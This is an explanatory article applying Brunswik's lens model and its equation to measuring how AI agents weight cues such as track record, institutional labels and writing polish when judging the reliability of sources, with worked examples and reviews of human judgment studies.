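# How well AI agents weight cues when judging the reliability of sources, tools and collaborators

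## Judging reliability from cues: the lens model and its terms

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by searching the web, calling software tools, or handing part of the work to other agents. Much of the information it uses comes from sources it cannot check, so it has to use imperfect cues to estimate how far to rely on them. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment in people since the mid-twentieth century. Many of them use Egon Brunswik's lens model, which also applies to agents with few changes.

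Suppose an agent planning a trip needs to know whether a ferry runs on Sundays. The regional tourist board reports on its website that there is a Sunday ferry, but a local resident reports on their own site that there is none. The agent can see each source's name and a log of earlier timetable reports, in which the tourist board was right 6 times out of 10 and the resident 9 times out of 10. It can also see that the writing is polished on the board's site and full of typing errors on the resident's.

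The agent cannot see how reliable each source is. This reliability is the *criterion*, and the source's name, record and writing style are *cues* to it. *Cue validity* is the strength of the relation between a cue and the criterion. A timetable site's record has high validity if sites with good records mostly go on being right. Writing style has no validity if bad sites are as polished as good ones. *Cue weight* is how strongly a cue moves the agent's judgment, regardless of the cue's validity. *Achievement*, written r_a, is the correlation between the agent's judgments and the criterion.

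The ferry case alone can't show how valid each cue is or how much weight the agent gives it. An agent that sides with the tourist board may have relied on the name, the prose or both, and it may be right about the ferry whichever it used. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) quotes Brunswik as defining achievement, his term for accuracy, by an overall correlation "rather than in terms of single hits or misses". Measuring an agent's judgment therefore takes many cases in which the cues vary and the experimenter knows the truth.

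### Correlation and regression

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1 their paired values lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. Adding the same amount to every value of one quantity doesn't change the correlation, so an agent that rates every source 20 points too high can still have an achievement of 1 if it spaces the sources correctly.

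Linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of several others. For the agent's ratings it takes this form:

rating = a + b₁ × name + b₂ × record + b₃ × style + remainder

Here "name" might be 1 for an official body and 0 for anyone else, and "record" might be the percentage of past reports that were right. The fitting procedure chooses a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ to minimize the sum of the squared remainders. If b₂ is 0.5, a record ten points better adds five points to a source's rating when name and style stay the same. The weights can be compared with each other only after the cues are put on a common scale.

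Simple correlations between each cue and the ratings are easier to compute than a regression, but they can mislead when the cues are correlated with each other. For example, official bodies may also have better records. An agent that looks only at records will then rate official bodies higher, and a simple correlation will wrongly suggest that the name influenced the ratings. Regression can separate the two effects as long as the sample includes some official bodies with poor records and some amateurs with good ones. If two cues nearly always coincide, no calculation can separate their effects.

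Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, describe the judgment and the criterion as separate functions of the same cues. Regressing the judgment on the cues gives the weights the judge uses, and regressing the criterion on them gives the weights that would best predict it. Accuracy depends on how well the two sets of weights match, and the lens model equation expresses this relationship exactly.

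### Heider's lens and Brunswik's

The lens model takes its name from optics, where a convex lens can bring rays scattering from one point of light together at a second point. In Brunswik's diagram, the criterion is the first point, the cues are the rays, and the judgment is the second point.

Brunswik (1903–1955), who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, was not the first to use the lens image. The Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider had used it in a 1926 essay, *Ding und Medium* ("Thing and Medium"), where he described a lens as collecting what comes from one thing and shutting out what comes from others. Wolf (2003), in *Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik*, calls Heider the father of the analogy and notes that Brunswik credited him in 1952, when he published the full diagram. Heider's lens ends inside the organism, in the experience of a thing, whereas Brunswik placed measurable objects at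 both ends so that an experimenter could score the judgment against the world. Wolf reports that Heider complained in his notebooks about a "distorted lens analogy" and about cues combined by a simple kind of addition.

Brunswik studied perception, in particular how people see an object's real size even though its image on the retina shrinks with distance. Science News' *A Maverick Reclaimed* describes a small demonstration from 1934 in which people shown a distant pile of coins gave higher estimates of the coins' size and number when told that the coins were of high value. Value is a reasonable cue to size because more valuable coins tend to be larger, though it fails for the American dime, which is smaller than the nickel.

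*Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) reports a larger study. A recorder interrupted a student during her ordinary day, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured it. Over 93 such situations, her estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the true sizes (both on a logarithmic scale). This figure is less impressive than it looks because the objects ranged in size by a factor of about 100,000, and over such a range a correlation can stay high even when estimates are wrong by a factor of three or four.

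A cue's validity depends on the range of cases over which it is measured. In the same data, retinal size correlated at 0.70 with real size over all 93 situations, but at only 0.14 once Brunswik left out objects smaller than ten centimetres. The student's achievement hardly changed, at 0.95. Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was to sample situations from the environment to which the results should apply, just as researchers sample people from a population.

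Brunswik also had a standard for good judgment. Because every cue is fallible, a judge should use several and substitute another when one is missing, which he called vicarious functioning. The judge should also give more weight to more valid cues. By that standard, the agent with the ferry problem should give the record more weight than the prose, provided that records predict timetable accuracy better than prose does.

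### Hammond's clinicians

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to apply the lens model outside perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe the 1955 paper, which used data from his student F. J. Todd. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was each patient's score on a standard IQ test. The psychologists' median achievement was 0.47. Karelaia and Hogarth later found an average achievement of 0.55 across 259 judgment tasks.

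Earlier work had mostly measured only how accurate clinicians' judgments were. Hammond also examined how the clinicians made them. Using four Rorschach cues as predictors, he fitted one regression to the patients' IQ scores and a separate one to each clinician's estimates of those scores. Some clinicians used cues that did not predict IQ, while others neglected cues that did.

The regression for the IQ scores made predictions that correlated at 0.479 with the real scores, barely above the clinicians' median. That was the limit only for predictions that combined the four cues by addition. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, their median rose to 0.64.

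Hammond also tested whether a weighted sum describes clinicians' judgments. He fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. This is good evidence that the regression captures which cues matter to a judge, but weaker evidence that the judge adds them up, since other rules can produce much the same estimates. Hammond himself later said that he had overemphasised regression. Heider's complaint about addition was therefore fair, but it does not undermine the diagram. Dhami and Mumpower note that later researchers have fitted simple rules that rely on a single cue.

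The 1955 paper included a second data set, on patients' reactions to surgical anaesthesia, that had no objective outcome. Hammond could compare the regressions of two judges but could not tell which judge was right. Studies of agents have the same limit when they record which source an agent prefers without establishing which source was more reliable.

The terms have changed since then. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues use "ecological validity" for what is called cue validity here, and "cue utilization" for the judge's side of the diagram.

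### How a language model arrives at a judgment

When the judge in the diagram is an AI agent, it is a computer program. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) briefly describes how it works for psychologists. The program splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of several dozen layers, it computes an internal state for every token, which can draw on the states of earlier tokens but not later ones. It produces its answer from the last token's state after the final layer.

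From that last state, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Asked which of two sources is more reliable, it might assign 0.7 to "A" and 0.3 to "B". The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Usually it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so ten runs on the same question would give about seven answers of "A" and three of "B". A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Even then, runs can differ, because tiny rounding differences in the computation may change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

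Agents add further sources of variation. They often write long reasoning before they answer, and one different word early in that reasoning changes the probabilities of everything after it. A search may also return different pages on different days.

Mixed results don't necessarily show that an agent is wavering. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 1,383 runs in which an agent's stored memory conflicted with a written procedure. In runs with a clear outcome, agents followed the procedure 28% to 97% of the time, depending on the language model and the type of conflict. A figure such as 28% could mean that the agent acted differently across runs of the same case, or that it acted consistently within each case but differently between cases. Only repeated runs of identical cases can distinguish the two.

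Language models are easier to study than clinicians in one respect, because researchers can examine the models' internal states. Laubrock therefore uses two lens models in sequence, one from the cues to the internal state and one from the internal state to the answer. He asked six openly available language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the internal states separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round, so information in the internal states was not fully reflected in the answers.

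### The cues an agent meets

| Cue | What the agent sees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity label | A name, a type of publisher, a job title or role | Anyone can copy a label, and a good class of source has bad members |
| Track record | Past reports checked against the truth, or a summary of them | Short records are noisy, and old topics may differ from the new one |
| Evidence quality | Data, documents or test results offered in support | Length and polish can pass for support |
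| Independence | Whether two reports go back to the same origin | Ten articles based on one press release amount to one report |
| Repetition | How often a claim appears | Copying a claim does not make it truer |
| Order | Which report comes first or last | Position often has no validity at all |
| Stated confidence | "Certainly", or "90% sure" | Some sources are confident whether or not they are right |
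| Tool description | The provider's own text about what a tool does | The agent reads it before seeing any result, and the provider wants users |

An experimenter can calculate exactly how much weight a few of these cues deserve. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a hint from a "predictor" with a declared accuracy. On a four-option question, a predictor that is right 25% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options does no better than chance, so its hint deserves no weight. If the declared accuracy is below 25%, the hint is evidence against the option it names.

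Most cues have no such yardstick, and they tend to occur together. An official source tends to have an assured style and to appear high in search results, so an agent that favours it could be responding to its official status, its style or its search rank. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends separating a source's authority from the persuasiveness of its writing, and varying dates and independent origin while keeping the candidate answers the same. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) similarly uses conflicting sources that differ in their past records, in whether they share an origin and in the order of presentation. It also distinguishes *recognition*, correctly reporting a cue when asked (such as which source has the better record), from the cue's influence on the final choice.

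### Why accuracy alone does not diagnose a judge

Suppose that in 100 pairs of sources, the more reliable source has the better record in 80 pairs and the more polished writing in 60. An agent that always picks the more polished source gets 60 pairs right. An agent that goes by the record in a third of the pairs and picks at random in the rest also gets 60 right, about 27 from the record and 33 by luck.

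The two agents have equal scores but unrelated faults. Taking the majority answer from twenty runs leaves the polish-loving agent at 60, because it makes the same mistakes every time. The same procedure raises the erratic agent's score towards 80 if its random picks fall on different pairs in each run, because the chance errors cancel out. An instruction to go by the record could greatly improve the first agent but would add nothing for the second, which is already trying to do that. Even a faultless judge would score 60 if the best available cue picked out the better source only 60 times in 100.

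Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* about agents moving through simple grid worlds described in text. The information an agent needed was often more reliably present in its internal states than in its behaviour, and a count of failures would not have revealed this. They add that their measurements alone do not identify the cause of each failure.

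In a pilot test by Laubrock, four commercial language models read short chat messages, many of them AI-written, and judged who had written each one. None labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, but this raw score is misleading because it hides a large difference between the models. The models also rated their confidence, and those ratings give the chance that a model finds a randomly chosen AI message more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached between 0.69 and 0.90, so it ranked the messages fairly well but set its threshold for answering "AI" far too high. GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones, and changing its threshold would not fix that.

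## The lens model equation, with two agents worked through

An agent that falls for polished writing and an agent that follows the right cue only some of the time can be equally accurate. The lens model equation separates their faults by splitting achievement into parts:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Every quantity on the right side of the equation comes from two regressions on the same cues, one of the criterion and one of the agent's judgments. The subscript e stands for the environment and s for the subject, the psychologists' word for the person under study.

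- *Predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion and the predictions of its regression.
- *Consistency*, R_s, is the correlation between the judgments and the predictions of their regression.
- *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the agent's weights stand in roughly the same proportions as the best weights.
- *Residual agreement*, C, is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

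The equation's present form comes from a referee. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch had submitted an earlier version to *Psychological Review*, and the editor sent the manuscript to Ledyard R Tucker, a specialist in the statistics of psychological measurement. An obituary of Tucker in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004, Volume 19* quotes Hammond's account of what followed. Tucker's review contained a simpler version of the equation, and Hammond was so impressed that he urged the editor to publish the review. This astonished Tucker, who had found nothing wrong with the manuscript. He rewrote the review to focus on G, and the journal published both papers in 1964.

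### From two regressions to one equation

The derivation is short if every quantity is first standardised, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Standardised quantities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between two of them is the average of their product over all cases.

Each regression splits its standardised target into a prediction, P, and a remainder, U:

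criterion = P_e + U_e

judgment = P_s + U_s

Achievement is the average of criterion × judgment. Multiplying out gives four averages:

r_a = avg(P_e·P_s) + avg(P_e·U_s) + avg(U_e·P_s) + avg(U_e·U_s)

Both averages that pair a prediction with a remainder are zero. Regression minimises the squared remainders, which leaves the remainders uncorrelated with every cue. If they still tended to rise with track record, for example, a larger weight on track record would have made the squared remainders smaller. P_e and P_s are weighted sums of the same cues, so neither correlates with either remainder.

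The average of P_e·P_s equals G, the correlation between P_e and P_s, times their two standard deviations. When a regression's target is standardised, the standard deviation of its predictions equals their correlation with the target, so a regression that explains little makes predictions that hardly vary. The two standard deviations are therefore R_e and R_s, and the average is G·R_e·R_s.

The average of U_e·U_s works the same way. The squared standard deviations of a prediction and its remainder add up to 1, so the remainders have standard deviations of √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²). The product of these two standard deviations and C is the last term of the equation.

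The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of ratings, even if the agent didn't produce them by adding up cues or reliability in the world isn't a sum of cues. Both regressions must, however, use the same cues and the same cases. If a researcher gives one regression a cue that the other lacks, the averages that were zero may no longer be zero, and the equation can fail.

When C is zero, the equation becomes r_a = G·R_e·R_s. Neither G nor R_s can exceed 1, so achievement cannot exceed R_e. An agent with ideal weights and no slips would exactly reproduce the predictions of the best weighted sum, and its achievement would equal R_e, the limit set by the cues. A judge can beat that limit only with a positive C, by picking up something useful that the regression of the criterion on the cues misses. Hammond's clinicians seem to have done this by reading what their patients had said, which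 took them past the limit for a weighted sum of the four inkblot cues.

### Two agents with the same achievement

Suppose two agents rate the reliability of many websites, and researchers then check how reliable each site actually is. The agents see three cues for each site: its track record, its institutional label (how official the publisher is) and the polish of its writing. To keep the arithmetic simple, the cues are standardised and uncorrelated with each other, and C is zero. The numbers are invented.

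The weights that best predict reliability are 0.6 for track record, 0.3 for the label and 0 for polish. So if one site's record is a standard deviation better than another's, the site is on average 0.6 standard deviations more reliable. With uncorrelated cues, the correlation between a regression's predictions and its target is the square root of the sum of the squared weights:

R_e = √(0.6² + 0.3² + 0²) = √0.45 = 0.67

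Agent A gives track record a weight of 0.2, the label 0.5 and polish 0.7, so its R_s is 0.88 by the same formula. Agent B's weights are 0.36, 0.18 and 0, so its R_s is 0.40.

To find G, multiply the best weight for each cue by the agent's weight, add up the products, and divide by R_e·R_s:

G for agent A = (0.6×0.2 + 0.3×0.5 + 0×0.7) / (0.67×0.88) = 0.27 / 0.59 = 0.46

G for agent B = (0.6×0.36 + 0.3×0.18 + 0×0) / (0.67×0.40) = 0.27 / 0.27 = 1

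| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on track record (best: 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Weight on institutional label (best: 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Weight on polish (best: 0) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Matching, G | 0.46 | 1 |
| Achievement, r_a | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Achievement if perfectly consistent, G·R_e | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Achievement if perfectly matched, R_e·R_s | 0.59 | 0.27 |

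Both agents have an achievement of 0.27. Agent A consistently applies a bad policy, giving the most weight to a useless cue. Agent B has a perfect policy. It weights the record twice as heavily as the label and ignores polish, but the cues account for only 16% of the variance in its ratings (0.40 squared). This is the only reason B's weights look small. Because the ratings are standardised, any variation unrelated to the cues shrinks all the weights in proportion.

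The last two rows of the table show how much each repair would improve achievement. If agent A became perfectly consistent, its achievement would rise only from 0.27 to 0.31, while agent B's would rise to 0.67, the most that these cues allow. Better weights would raise A to 0.59 and leave B unchanged. Averaging repeated runs is one way to approximate a consistent version of an agent, if the inconsistency is random. Karelaia and Hogarth interpret G·R_e as an estimate of how well a regression model of a judge's judgments would do in the judge's place.

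They also report the product G·R_s. It is 0.40 for both agents, so it can't help in choosing a repair, although it seems a fair measure of a judge's skill because it leaves out the difficulty of the task.

Two agents with equal achievement can still behave differently on a given case. In the ferry example, the resident had the better record, while the tourist board had the official label and the smoother prose. Suppose each source is one standard deviation from the average on every cue, in opposite directions. The best weights put the resident ahead by 0.6 standard deviations, while Agent A's weights put the board ahead by 2. If the unexplained part of each agent's ratings follows a bell curve, Agent A will prefer the board in more than 99 of 100 such pairs, and Agent B will prefer the resident in about 61. Agent A makes up the loss on other pairs, where the cues it relies on happen to favour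 the more reliable source. But its errors are predictable, so anyone who wants to mislead it can do so just by polishing a source's prose.

*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* applies the equation to real judges, comparing nurses' assessments of written patient cases with their assessments of physically simulated patients. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients. In a version of the equation for yes-or-no outcomes, the drop came from G. The consistency term did not differ, nor did the nurses' agreement with themselves when they judged a case again. Like agent A, the nurses used the cues, here vital signs and symptoms, in a way that fitted the outcomes less well.

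### What each term can hide

G is often called knowledge, but an agent can have a fairly high G without knowing much about the cues. In the example above, an agent that gave equal weight to track record, label and polish would have a G of 0.77, even though it had failed to notice that polish is worthless. With a single cue, G can only be 1 or −1, so it shows only whether the agent uses the cue in the right direction.

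Correlated cues inflate G further. Suppose that only track record predicts reliability, that official labels correlate with it at 0.9, and that an agent looks only at labels. Its G is 0.9. The agent would do well until it met an environment where labels and track records were less correlated. The psychologist N. John Castellan criticised G in 1973 and again in 1992, arguing that mathematical constraints limit what it can mean. Karelaia and Hogarth found little sign of the problem in their own data, but they point out that many of the studies used a few uncorrelated cues, where the problem is least likely to appear. Web pages have many cues, and those cues are correlated.

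G also depends on which cues the researcher lists. Suppose that a fourth cue, such as whether a site does its own reporting, is uncorrelated with the other three and predicts reliability with a weight of 0.4, and that agent B ignores it. Adding this cue to both regressions raises R_e from 0.67 to 0.78 and lowers B's G from 1 to 0.86, although B's ratings haven't changed. R_e also depends on the list of cues, the sample of cases and the use of a weighted sum. A low R_e may mean that reliability is hard to judge, or only that the researcher missed a good cue.

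R_s, the term with the most misleading name, measures how well a weighted sum of the listed cues reproduces the judgments. Karelaia and Hogarth label it "response linearity" in their diagram. An agent can follow a fixed rule perfectly and still score below 1. Suppose an agent trusts a source only if it is official and has a good record. If half the sources are official, half have good records and the two cues are unrelated, the agent's R_s is 0.82. Kaufmann and colleagues note that when cues combine non-additively, as they do here, it may be impossible to determine how important any single cue is.

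Changes of policy also lower R_s. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object that the equation assigns a judge one fixed set of weights, whereas people adjust their weights as they learn which cues predict the outcome. A low R_s may reflect such changes, but it doesn't show when they happened. The objection applies equally to an agent whose context fills up over a long task. If an agent used only track record for the first half of a test and only labels for the second, its R_s would be 0.71 and its weights would suggest that it used both cues equally throughout. Fitting the regression separately to early and late cases would reveal the switch.

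Agent B's low consistency could therefore mean either that its ratings contain random noise or that they perfectly follow a cue nobody listed, such as a site's position in the search results. In the second case, B is consistent in the everyday sense, and averaging its runs would not improve its ratings.

Residual agreement, C, captures useful information that the regressions miss. It is positive if the agent uses a valid cue that the researcher left out, or combines the listed cues in a non-additive way that also holds in the world. Its effect depends on how much the regressions leave unexplained. A C of 0.3 would raise agent A's achievement from 0.27 to 0.37, but agent B's to 0.47, because B's regression leaves far more of its ratings unexplained. A C of zero means only that the unexplained parts of the two regressions don't correlate, which could reflect random noise in the ratings or systematic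 reliance on something irrelevant.

Human studies support reading C as a sign of unlisted information. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 when experimenters gave people the cue values and 0.13 when people had to work them out themselves. It averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices.

Karelaia and Hogarth point out that correlational measures, such as achievement (r_a), implicitly assume that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size and is the same for overestimates and underestimates. But an agent that installs a malicious tool does more damage than one that passes over a good tool, and r_a doesn't reflect the difference.

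### How people score

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results published between 1954 and 2006. Their 2007 working paper covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 individual judgments. It reports a mean achievement of 0.55, and means of 0.81 for matching, 0.80 for consistency, 0.79 for predictability and 0.05 for residual agreement. The 2008 published version covers a somewhat different set of 249 environments from 86 papers. Its summary reaches the same general conclusion, that achievement is fairly high on average and that people can perform about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones.

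G varied widely across groups, from about 0 to 1, with a median of 0.91, so most groups matched well and a minority matched very badly. Achievement correlated more strongly with G (0.77) than with R_s (0.52) or R_e (0.40). Groups that matched better also tended to be more consistent.

With the mean components in the equation, G·R_e·R_s contributes 0.51 and the term with C only 0.02. The mean of C is uncertain because Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero wherever a paper didn't report it. They considered this reasonable for experiments with artificially generated data.

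The average person in these studies was more like agent B than agent A, though much less inconsistent than B. G·R_e averaged 0.64 and achievement averaged 0.55, so perfect consistency would have raised achievement by about 0.09. The best weights for the two invented agents, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, are what Karelaia and Hogarth call non-compensatory, meaning that each weight is larger than all the smaller ones put together. People found such tasks relatively hard. Over 54 environments of this type, which are a closer comparison for the two agents, people averaged 0.80 for matching (G), 0.74 for consistency (R_s) and 0.51 for achievement. Agent A falls far short of them on matching, and agent B falls far short on consistency.

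Other reviews report lower human achievement. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* (Kaufmann and Athanasou, 2009) found a mean of 0.42 over 43 tasks, ranging from 0.22 in psychology to 0.58 in a mixed group of other professions. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found 0.39 over 49 tasks before correcting for measurement error.

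The choice of tasks probably explains most of the gap. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies in which people received feedback or could learn during the task, whereas people could learn in 186 of Karelaia and Hogarth's 259 environments. In the 67 environments where they couldn't, Karelaia and Hogarth's means were 0.44 for achievement, 0.70 for G, 0.77 for R_s and 0.72 for R_e, which are much closer to what Kaufmann and colleagues found. These lower numbers are a fairer comparison for an agent that meets unfamiliar sources and never finds out whether it was right to trust them.

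| | Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching, G | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| G·R_e | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The corrected column adjusts for random measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measurement's reliability, which is the correlation between two measurements of the same thing. For example, an achievement of 0.40 from physicians whose repeated judgments correlate at 0.73 becomes 0.40/√0.73, or 0.47. Many studies don't report reliabilities, so Kaufmann and colleagues filled in 0.73, an average from earlier research, for medical judgments and assumed 0.90 in education,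 psychology and the mixed group. They treated objective outcomes, such as an X-ray of the arteries, as free of error.

Correcting for errors in the criterion makes sense, because those errors aren't the judge's fault. It makes less sense to correct for a judge's own unreliability, which is part of what R_s is meant to measure. The corrected achievement of 0.45 describes judges who are more consistent than the people who took part. For someone who runs an agent once and acts on the answer, the uncorrected 0.39 is the better comparison.

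The correction to G is also doubtful. Agent B's ratings are mostly noise, yet its G is still 1, because noise in the judgments lowers R_s and doesn't affect G, except through sampling error in the weights when cases are few. The corrected averages for G, R_s and R_e multiply to 0.53, well above the corrected achievement of 0.45, while the uncorrected ones multiply to 0.35, a little below 0.39. The products needn't match achievement exactly, because the averages cover slightly different sets of tasks, but the excess after correction suggests that the procedure corrects for some of the same error more than once.

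### More cues, worse matching

People match the best weights less closely when they have more cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, G averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. R_s didn't change with the number of cues. Achievement was 0.63 with two cues, 0.55 with three and 0.51 with more, although the drop from 0.55 to 0.51 was not statistically significant.

The number of cues may not fully explain the difference in G. Cues were uncorrelated in 80% of the three-cue environments but in only 15% of those with more than three, and G was lower where cues were correlated even after Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues. Agents that judge sources usually face many correlated cues, so 0.71 is a better human benchmark for them than the overall mean of 0.81. It is still a rough benchmark, because the people in these studies were predicting things like bankruptcies,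 hail and exam results.

In environments with more than three cues, people who had to work out the cue values themselves reached a G of 0.80 and an achievement of 0.62, while people who got the values from the experimenter reached 0.67 and 0.46. The people given the values were more consistent, though (0.83 against 0.75). If agents resemble people in this, a test that presents sources as a table of scores will make an agent look more consistent, and worse at weighting cues, than it would be when reading real pages.

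## Setting up a measurement: outcome, cues, cases and elicitation

Several choices affect the result of a test. Besides how to present the cues, an evaluator must decide what the agent will judge, where the cases come from, what to record, and whether to ask the agent how it weights the cues.

### What counts as reliable

In the ferry example, a reliable source could be one that is right about the Sunday ferry, one whose timetable reports are usually right, or one that helps with planning this trip. Predicting each of these criteria requires different cue weights.

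Suppose an evaluator records three cues for many travel sites: the site's track record, whether its report includes a scan of the operator's timetable, and how many routes it covers. The cues are again standardised and uncorrelated, and the numbers are invented. The agent gives the track record seven times as much weight as the scan and ignores the number of routes.

| Criterion | Best weight on record | Best weight on scan | Best weight on coverage | The agent's G |
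|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's long-run accuracy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| The truth of this report | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Usefulness for this trip | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 |

Although the agent uses the same weights in every row, its matching ranges from perfect to poor. A scan is good evidence for the report it accompanies but weak evidence about the site's other reports. If the user only wants to know about one ferry, the scan is the best cue and the agent neglects it, but an evaluator who scores the agent on long-run accuracy will miss this.

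Some criteria are also harder to predict than others. Suppose half the sites are right 60% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Even a judge who knew every site's exact accuracy could only reach a correlation of 0.35 with the truth of single reports, because the worse sites are often right too. If the criterion is the share of ten checked reports that were right, the limit rises to 0.76, and with a hundred reports it rises to 0.97. Low achievement on single reports may therefore be weak evidence of poor judgment. The noise in the criterion lowers R_e but does not change G, apart from sampling error.

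Sometimes no outcome is available. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) note that the question may have no correct answer, the outcome may be confidential, or it may arrive after the study ends. Researchers can instead use expert judgments as the criterion. In the Brunswik Society's 2016 newsletter, Claudia González-Vallejo describes scoring shoppers' judgments of cereals and snacks against NuVal, an algorithm that rates the nutritional value of food. For web sources, the criterion could be a media-rating organisation's scores. However, the experts' biases can become part of the criterion. If the raters favour official publishers, official labels will have high validity by construction, and an agent with the same bias will get a high G.

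The evaluator also needs outcomes for the sources the agent rejected. The same newsletter describes an experiment modelled on airport screening, in which people found out whether they were right only when they chose to search a passenger. Logs from a working agent have a similar gap, because users tend to discover errors in the sources the agent relied on but not to learn which rejected sources were good.

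Finally, the agent's question has to match the criterion. If the prompt asks which site is more trustworthy in general but the evaluator scores the answer against the truth of one report, a low G may reflect only that mismatch.

### Sampled cases and constructed cases

Brunswik's representative design keeps the cue values, correlations and validities of the real environment, preferably by sampling real cases at random. To test a search agent, an evaluator could draw queries at random from users' logs and keep the pages each search returned.

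The evaluator must first say which environment the sample represents. Brunswik conceded that his study of size estimates lacked a precisely defined population. The choice matters for language models because results on one kind of text can reverse on another. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a language model's training data. The model then judged authorship better on newspaper and textbook material, but on chat messages it tended to label human writing as AI and AI writing as human.

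The usual alternative is a factorial design, in which the evaluator constructs cases by combining every level of each cue with every level of the others. Three cues with two levels each give eight kinds of source, and each kind appears equally often, so the cues are uncorrelated. If two versions of a case differ only in the label and the agent's judgment changes, either the label or random variation between runs caused the change. A sample of real pages gives weaker evidence of the label's effect, because an official label comes with other features that the evaluator may not have listed.

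Brunswik objected that a factorial design separates variables that belong together and can produce cases that never occur. He compared such a case to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". An example would be an anonymous account with a government seal and a perfect record on ferry times. Researchers in his tradition mostly ignored the objection when they made up their cases. Dhami and colleagues found 42 studies in that tradition that used hypothetical cases. Of these, 33 had a factorial design, and none of them removed the unrealistic combinations.

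A factorial design also has no cue validities of its own. The evaluator invented the sources, so none of them is actually reliable or unreliable, and there is no outcome to regress on the cues. The design can yield cue weights and consistency (R_s), but not matching (G), predictability (R_e) or achievement.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used a design of this kind. They gave 13 openly available language models pairs of tables about fictional subjects, such as people, buildings and products. The two tables in each pair came from invented sources and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The 7,440 pairs show which types of source the models favour (see the section on names and labels), but not whether that preference is a mistake, since neither version of the detail is true.

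They can still reveal whether the preferences are coherent. *Moving LLM evaluation forward* (Polonioli, 2025) borrows Hammond's distinction between coherence, the internal consistency of judgments, and correspondence, their fit with the world. A coherent judge who prefers governments to newspapers and newspapers to private individuals should also prefer governments to individuals. All 13 language models passed this test, but a judge who ranked every source in exactly the wrong order could pass it too.

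### Attaching an outcome to constructed cases

An evaluator can generate outcomes for constructed cases from a formula, for example by setting each source's reliability at 0.6 × record + 0.3 × label + noise. G then has a definite value, but the agent cannot know the formula unless the evaluator describes it or lets the agent learn from feedback. Otherwise, a low G may mean only that the agent's expectations differ from the formula, and those expectations could be right for the real web.

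An evaluator can also take the statistics from real cases. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Hammond and others in which 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 real highways from ten cues, such as lane width. The researchers took eight cues from highway records and measured the other two from videotape. The criterion was each road's accident rate over seven years. The engineers saw the cues in an artificial form, as filmstrips, bar graphs or formulas, but the cues kept their real correlations and validities. An evaluator could do the same with a table of real websites and their checked accuracy.

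The evaluator can also calculate the ideal weights from the cues' errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes tests that gave language models two slightly different cues to the same quantity, one in an image and one in words. The closer a model's answer was to one cue's value, the more weight it had given that cue. To find the ideal weights, the researchers first measured each model's errors with one cue alone. In the standard calculation, a cue's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error, so a cue with a typical error of 2 should get four times the weight of a cue with a typical error of 4.

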